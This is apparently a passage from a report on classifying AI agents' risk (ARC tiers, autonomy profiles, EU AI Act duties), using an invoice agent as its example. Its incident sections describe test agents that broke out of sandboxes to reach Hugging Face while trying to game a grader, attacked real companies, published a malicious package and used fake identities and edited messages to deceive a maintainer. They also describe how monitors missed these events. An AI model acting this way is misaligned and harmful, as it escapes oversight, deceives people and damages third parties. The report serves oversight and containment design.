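| Fully local agent | Operator | Operator |

Someone who uses a hosted agent or a vendor's product depends on what the company publishes about how the agent is contained, and companies often publish nothing. The AI Agent Index found documented sandboxing for only nine of its 30 products. Some of the other 21 may have good sandboxes, but their customers have no easy way to find out.

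An agent on a personal computer often has no boundary. It normally runs under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. It may not need passwords, because the browser is already logged in to the user's email and shopping accounts. Giving the agent a narrow credential for one service does little to limit it if it can use the logged-in browser instead.

The user can give the agent a separate account, a virtual machine or an old laptop, and share a single folder with it. This removes much of the convenience, because people install such agents to work with their own files and logins. Rollback is also less reliable at home. A cloud-synced folder may copy a deletion to every device within seconds, but the agent can't alter backups on an unplugged drive.

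A hosted agent with its own cloud computer avoids part of this problem because it cannot reach the files on the user's laptop. It can still reach any accounts the user connects, and for most people the most important of these is email.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In 2026, containment boundaries failed at several organisations while they were testing how well AI models can hack. Developers run such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. They usually switch off some safeguards first, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything.

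OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July 2026, agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service they were allowed to use for installing software, and reached the internet through it. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this. OpenAI's products and customer data were unharmed.

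The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. Most of them already had the right answer to their task, but had concluded from public documents that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198.

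People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the messages on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage without realising how much the agents had been doing with it. Testing resumed, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

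Monitors that read the model's written reasoning might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the company hadn't applied such monitors to these tests. It now requires them for tests of its most capable models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also redesigning its network so that a flaw in one service doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

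### The Claude models that were online by mistake

Four Claude models attacked real systems in tests built by one of Anthropic's outside partners. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. There were four incidents, with different results:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
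- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model entered other organisations' accounts, but stopped once it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to end its task.

The last of these happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A wider search of 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

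Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later revised this view. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended. Containment should not rely on a model to notice that it has left the sandbox and turn back.

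### The UK test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with internet access it had deliberately given agents so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

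In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and it edited its earlier messages when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, not on any technical barrier.

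AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. The team detected the traffic through general network monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The fractions of runs are poor estimates of how often the models would do this again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

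### Boundaries that are broken and boundaries that are too wide

These cases had different causes, although news reports tend to call them all escapes. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes "containment failure", where an agent defeats a control, from "authority failure", where it uses access it already has for something nobody intended. OpenAI's agents broke a boundary, while AISI's agents didn't need to because their boundary allowed more access than the task required.

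The Claude incidents fall in between. Anthropic and its partner intended a narrow boundary, but the actual one was wide open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise contrasts the company's misconfiguration with AISI's deliberate choice. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also belongs in this group. It used an unintended internet connection to look up test answers, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

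These differences affect which precautions would have worked. If someone had tried to open a public website from inside each sandbox before the tests began, the page would probably have loaded in the Claude tests and exposed the mistake. In OpenAI's sandbox, the page would not have loaded, which would have wrongly reassured everyone, because the way out depended on flaws that nobody knew about. At AISI, the page would have loaded as planned.

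A broken boundary should be repaired and backed up by a second one, but if the boundary allows too much, someone needs to work out what access the task requires. AISI's agents, for example, needed to download software but not to post messages or create accounts. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test, where staff will have to justify internet access each time.

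Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, recommends reducing authority whenever one agent or program passes work to another. This would help with boundaries that are too wide, but it wouldn't stop an agent that finds a flaw in the software enforcing the rule. An overly wide boundary was also part of the problem in OpenAI's case, because the service for installing software had its own internet access and many sandboxes shared it.

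For the invoice agent, a boundary that is too wide is probably the more common danger. A company might connect the agent to email so that it can answer suppliers' questions. If a delivery is late and the agent's instructions are to resolve problems quickly, it could threaten a supplier with legal action in the company's name without bypassing any control.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports four milder kinds of behaviour, which weren't confined to hacking tests. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic security flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified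 each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Vázquez (2026) reports in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* that one of the unwanted actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Rollback can't fully undo a false tip, because the police can discard it but can't recover any time an officer has spent reading it or following it up.

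Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Vázquez reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already paused some training and cybersecurity tests after the July disclosures, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

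Disconnecting agents from the internet is the safest choice for the outside world, but it makes some tests less informative. An agent that books travel has to deal with live prices and broken pages, which saved copies of websites only partly reproduce. AISI hopes to keep more of this realism by controlling connections more finely. Customers will keep using agents on the live web, so any problems the tests miss will first appear there.

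### What the tests show about commercial agents

The figure of ten runs in 122, or 8%, is not an estimate of how often office agents will attack strangers. The models in these tests had instructions to hack something, and they ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Some of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt suggested that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The Claude runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work, which gave the agent a long time to look for ways around obstacles.

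Commercial safeguards seem to make a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's filters, which block hacking, would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. Both companies were testing their own products on incidents they already understood, so the safeguards may do worse against something new.

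Even so, ordinary deployers have reason to take the incidents seriously. The tests show that current models can sometimes defeat a professionally built sandbox, and a typical company's sandbox is probably weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a prompt injection could tell it to. The provider's filters might then block the attack, but someone running an open-weight model may have no such filters or may have removed them.

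The more ordinary risk is that an agent pursues a legitimate goal in a way its deployer didn't expect. An engineer interviewed by TechTarget points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. For example, if the invoice agent wrongly concludes that a payment has failed, it may send the payment again, find that the balance is lower than expected and move money between accounts to cover the gap. A filter for cyberattacks wouldn't detect this because no hacking is involved, but a daily spending limit would cap the loss.

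## Classifying whole agents, in research and in law

A company with fifty agents can't examine every permission and sandbox from scratch each time it buys or changes an agent. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed ways to classify whole agents. Some schemes give an agent several scores, while others assign a single risk level. Legal classification depends mainly on what people use the agent for.

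### Profiles with four scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile an agent by rating its properties separately on four scales from 0 to 5, including generality and efficacy (the agent's power to affect the world).

*Autonomy* follows the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. At A.2, a person has to be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, the agent does most of the work but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything alone in certain circumstances.

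*Goal complexity* describes how complicated a goal the agent can pursue. At GC.2, the agent pursues a single goal through a complex sequence of actions. At GC.3, it can split a goal into parts and pursue each one fairly directly. At GC.4, it can balance and order many parts, some of which are difficult on their own.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrated the profiles in 2025 with four systems that are now old:

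| System | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | G.1 | E.1 | GC.2 | A.3 |
| Waymo's car | G.2 | E.4 | GC.4 | A.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | G.3 | E.2 | GC.3 | A.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | G.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | A.3 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score for different reasons. AlphaGo chooses every move, but people start and end its games. Claude can carry out a long series of actions without direct supervision. AlphaGo's goal is simpler than the car's because AlphaGo only has to win, while the car has to obey traffic rules and weigh safety against speed and comfort.

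Each score suggests different precautions. Highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring, and agents that act in the physical world need strict safety measures. Agents with complex goals are harder to check. A company can compare an agent's summary of a contract with one written by a person, but it has no reference answer for a year-long payment plan that balances cash reserves, late fees and relations with suppliers.

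Goal complexity is probably the hardest of the four to score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the length of an agent's tasks with the length of tasks people do. They also relate the levels to classes of problem in computer science, but they associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with NP (roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find), so this doesn't separate the two levels.

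The profiles also leave out access to information. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in every environment, even if it can read every personnel file in the company. None of the four scores reflects who controls the agent, either. An invoice agent on a provider's servers and an identical one on a fraudster's laptop would have the same profile, even though no provider could switch off the one on the laptop.

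Safin and Balta handle digital actions better. They pair autonomy with five levels of *agency*, which describe what an agent can perceive and affect. The invoice agent would be at level 1 if it drafted replies from text the clerk pasted in, and at level 2 if it could also run safe local tools, such as a check for missing fields. It would reach level 3 by reading outside systems, level 4 by saving payments that someone can still amend, and level 5 by sending the money.

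This scale distinguishes a pending payment from a completed one, which the efficacy matrix can't do. But it puts both a €5 payment and a €5 million payment at level 5, and it doesn't record who controls the agent.

### One tier from twelve scores

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives each agent a single risk tier. It is for organisations that assess agents they have built themselves. It derives seven types of agent from four axes: function and domain, autonomy and human supervision, operating environment, and authority and access.

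The assessor then scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, decision scope and control over other agents;
- authority to act, access to other systems and reversibility;
- scale of possible harm, and whether risks compound over time;
- memory, data sensitivity, risks from combining data, and ways for data to leave.

The framework includes an illustrative score for each type:

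| Type | Example | Average score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Deep research agent | 2.33 | 3 (high) |
| Coding assistant | Autocomplete for programmers | 1.17 | 2 (medium) |
| Decision support system | Clinical advice tool | 1.42 | 3 (high) |
| Physical agent | Self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 (high) |
| Knowledge assistant | Question-answering agent | 1.17 | 2 (medium) |
| Tool-using agent | Agent that queries databases | 2.08 | 3 (high) |
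| Transaction agent | Trading agent | 1.25 | 2 (medium) |

An agent is in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user only observes it. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 1 if it scores 1 on every dimension.

The average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, and an average of 1.5 is impossible without at least one score of 2 or 3. The rule is therefore simpler than it looks:

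tier = highest of the twelve scores, or 3 if the user only observes

The framework uses the highest score so that no number of low-risk properties can cancel out a high-risk one. An average would have hidden the risk in the decision support system, which is in Tier 3 only because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

The drawback is that almost nothing counts as low risk. Even an autocomplete tool that only makes suggestions is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of scoring 1 on each of the 12 dimensions, its chance of being in Tier 1 would be 0.9¹² ≈ 28%. According to the framework, strict controls could discourage useful products, but early attention to risks helps products last.

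Its treatment of payments is harder to defend. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions and a 1 for read-only or advisory agents. Yet the example transaction agent gets a 1, even though the framework defines this type by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions. A 3 would have put it in Tier 3, but it is instead in a lower tier than a tool that advises doctors.

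The types also overlap. The invoice agent executes payments by calling outside tools, so it could count as either a transaction agent or a tool-using agent. The framework does advise scoring the particular system instead of relying on its type.

ARC doesn't address who holds the model's weights or who can stop the agent. Its section on coding assistants includes four "deployment models", but these describe how much the assistant can do, from suggesting code to working on live systems. The framework's developers plan to cover procurement later, which would help companies that buy their agents from a vendor.

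### How EU law sorts agents

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists a small group of banned practices, high-risk uses with strict duties, limited-risk uses, and everything else. High-risk uses include CV sorting and credit scoring.

The EU AI Act doesn't define an "agent", but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights it affects. The paper applies this to nine categories of agent, including agents for accounting, recruitment and customer service.

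Most of these agents use similar language models and tools, but the Act attaches very different duties to them. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes may be subject only to transparency duties.

External actions matter mainly because they make other laws apply. An agent that reads customers' emails has to comply with data protection law, and one that publishes posts may fall under the EU's rules for online platforms. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start by listing everything the agent does, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects.

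#### A recruitment agent's duties

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, interviews some of them by chat and drafts rejection emails. Its output affects people's access to jobs. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the firm can't avoid that classification by calling the agent an "assistant".

Nannini and colleagues finished their paper in April 2026, before the EU postponed some of the deadlines. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The agent's main duties now have these dates:

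| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Follow data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions about people | Employer, and the firm where it handles the data | Already |
| Make sure applicants know they are talking to an AI | Firm, as provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated text so that software can recognise it | Firm, as provider | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
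| Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, allow human oversight, secure the agent and assess its conformity | Firm, as provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Follow the instructions for use and assign people to oversee the agent | Employer, as deployer | From 2 December 2027 |

High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply with the EU's rules by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the high-risk dates, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the marking dates.

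The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how a provider manages quality. Until the others are ready, firms are less certain how to meet the requirements.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the security duty requires software outside the model to enforce the limits on an agent's access. If a recruiter has to approve each rejection, the recruitment agent shouldn't have a function that sends email without approval.

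#### General-purpose agents and changes of use

An agent sold for almost any task is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) focus on what the provider says the system is for. If the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertisements showed the agent ranking job applicants.

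A customer also takes on the provider's duties if it changes an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the agent high-risk. A company would do this by buying an invoice agent and using it to screen CVs. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model can also create duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidance treats a company as the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its old invoices would use far less than that. But it could still be the provider of the agent it builds around the model, because the Act regulates models and systems separately.

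#### What the EU's approach misses

An invoice agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it could send €100,000 to a fraudster. A recruitment agent that only ranks CVs is high-risk, even if a person makes every decision. This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, because applicants can't protect themselves from an unfair ranking, whereas a company can limit its own agent's payments. But it means a company can't use the legal category to decide how tightly to control an agent.

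The research schemes mostly leave out responsibility, but the Act covers it by giving model providers, system providers and deployers different duties. A company still can't tell from these roles who can read an agent's logs or stop it at night.

The rules for models already face a difficult case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's response to the incidents in which agents attacked real systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Many of the Act's duties concern systems and models that companies put on the market or into use, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

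### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for agentic AI looks more closely at how an agent works, including whether its tools can write as well as read. Giving the invoice agent access to the bank would therefore matter under this framework, even though it wouldn't make the agent high-risk in the EU. But the framework is voluntary guidance, so a careless company can ignore it.

In the US, the government's standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. A month earlier, the government had asked for comments on prompt injection, poisoned data and agents that meet the wording of a goal but not its intention. It also asked how agents should prove their identity, which would help a bank, for example, tell an agent from its owner.

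The request for comments could eventually lead to common technical rules, but it doesn't impose any duties. Some existing US guidance leaves agents out. ARC points out that the Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Four versions of the invoice agent

Knowing an agent's range of tasks, its type of output and who controls its deployment can be more useful to a company than knowing its legal category. Four versions of the invoice agent show how these three factors affect its safeguards.

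In the chat version, the clerk pastes in a supplier's message and sends the reply herself. The vendor's version is part of the company's accounting software. It matches invoices to orders and updates the ledger, but an employee releases the payments. The hybrid version is a coding agent on the clerk's computer, with a shell, access to her email and a connection to the bank. The fully local version runs an open-weight model on the company's server. It can only read invoices and orders, message the clerk and pay suppliers who are already in the ledger.

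| | Provider's chat | Vendor's product | Hybrid with payment access | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | General-purpose, though the clerk uses it for one job | Specialised | General-purpose, because of the shell | Specialised by its tools |
| Output | Text only | Changes records but can't pay | Takes actions, including payments | Takes actions, including payments |
| Where it runs and who controls it | Provider runs it; clerk controls what she sends | Vendor runs it; company controls access and some settings | Provider runs the model; company controls the tools and the computer | Company runs and controls everything |
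| Main risk | Clerk sends a wrong answer or shares confidential data | A repeated error that the company can't investigate | A prompt injection leads to theft of money or data | A mistake or flaw that nobody outside the company notices or fixes |
| Responsible party | Company for what it sends; provider for the service | Vendor for the agent; company for the access it gives | Company for the agent's actions; provider for the model | Company |
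| Minimum safeguards | Check amounts and account numbers; limit what staff may paste | Approve changes to suppliers' accounts; get access to logs and a way to stop the agent | Separate machine; payments only to known accounts; daily limit at the bank; approval for large payments | Daily limit at the bank; own monitoring and backups; a named person who can stop and update it |

The "responsible" party here is the one that should prevent a problem and deal with it. A court might hold a different party liable, and a contract could divide the work differently, for example if a vendor agrees to monitor payments.

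The hybrid version needs the most protection against theft, mainly because of its shell and email access. With the same tools, the fully local version would be just as exposed, and it would have no provider to look for attacks. An agent's safeguards therefore shouldn't depend only on where it runs.

The research schemes would miss some of these differences. As worded, ARC's rubric puts both the hybrid and fully local versions in Tier 3 because both can execute payments, but only the hybrid version has a provider that can fix a flaw in its model.

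### Does the classification survive a new tool?

Companies often add tools to an agent after approving it, so its classification can quickly go out of date. How much a new tool matters depends on what the agent could already do.

Adding a calculator wouldn't change any of the local agent's answers. Safin and Balta similarly argue that a tool increases agency only if it widens what the agent can accomplish in its task. Adding a web browser would change a great deal, because the agent could then do many other kinds of work, might encounter prompt injections, and might get around the limits on its payment function.

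An agent's legal category changes for different reasons. If the vendor's agent gained the power to make payments, it could do far more damage but probably still wouldn't be high-risk under the AI Act. If the company instead gave it a folder of CVs to rank, it would become high-risk without gaining any power to act. So a company has to look out for new uses of an agent as well as new tools.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask at what point a changed agent becomes a different agent. They leave this open but recommend reassessing agents regularly in the setting where people use them. A company could require a new assessment whenever an agent gets a new model, data source, credential or purpose, or a tool that lets it do something new.

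Some changes to an agent are hard to notice. A vendor might add a "send" function to an email connector that could previously only read, or the agent's stored notes might gradually change its behaviour. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

### Would two people give the same answer?

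A classification is of little use if different people classify the same agent differently. The best evidence on this comes from Stein's study of agent tools, where raters agreed much more on what a tool was for than on whether a server was narrow or general-purpose. The question about range may therefore be the least reliable of the three, although Stein's raters judged servers, not whole agents.

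There is less evidence about the larger schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored their four systems without reporting whether independent raters would agree. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used the same four dimensions to define agents for a review of 1,304 benchmark papers. This suggests that researchers find the dimensions useful, but not that different researchers would give an agent the same scores.

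ARC acknowledges that people may interpret its rubric differently. Its rule of using the highest score makes this worse, because a single mistake can change the tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but a rater has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each dimension. The chance of putting the agent in Tier 3 is then

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Two such raters would disagree about the tier roughly half the time. Real errors wouldn't be independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that long questionnaires need very clear questions.

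Questions about facts should be answered more consistently than questions about degree. Two people may disagree about whether an agent has "enterprise-wide" effects, but they can test whether it can pay an account that isn't in the ledger, as long as they both test the same version with the same settings.

### Risks that a single score can hide

ARC's rule prevents an average from hiding one very high score, but it can miss the risk from a combination of moderate ones. Suppose an invoice agent reads confidential customer records, opens emails from strangers and sends replies through a controlled mail server. It could score 2 for both data sensitivity and the ways data can leave. No dimension covers whether outsiders can write what the agent reads. If its other scores are no higher than 2, the agent is in Tier 2.

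An agent that reads the same records but only messages the clerk could also be in Tier 2. But only the first agent has all three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, so it is much easier to use to steal data.

A company could add rules that put an agent in the highest tier if it has all three abilities, or if it reads outside material and makes payments. But someone has to know about a dangerous combination before writing a rule for it. With separate scores, a reviewer at least has a chance to notice a new one.

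### The case for simple tiers

There are too many possible detailed profiles for anyone to write a rule for each. Four scales with six levels each allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and ARC's twelve dimensions allow 3¹² = 531,441. Three tiers need only three sets of rules, which employees can remember and auditors can check.

Simple tiers also help a company decide which agents to review most closely. If 40 of its 50 agents can only read public information, a short review may be enough for those, and the security team can spend most of its time on the few that handle payments or confidential data. A small company without a security team may not complete a twelve-part assessment, and a rough tier would be better than nothing.

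The best compromise is probably to assign each agent a tier based on a short set of factual questions, and to record the answers with the tier. The company could ask whether the agent can spend money, make changes that are hard to undo, read confidential data or make decisions about people. It should also ask whether outsiders can write what the agent reads, and who can stop the agent. For the hybrid invoice agent, the manager would know from the tier to arrange a full review, and the reviewer would know from the answers to start with the clerk's inbox and the bank connection.
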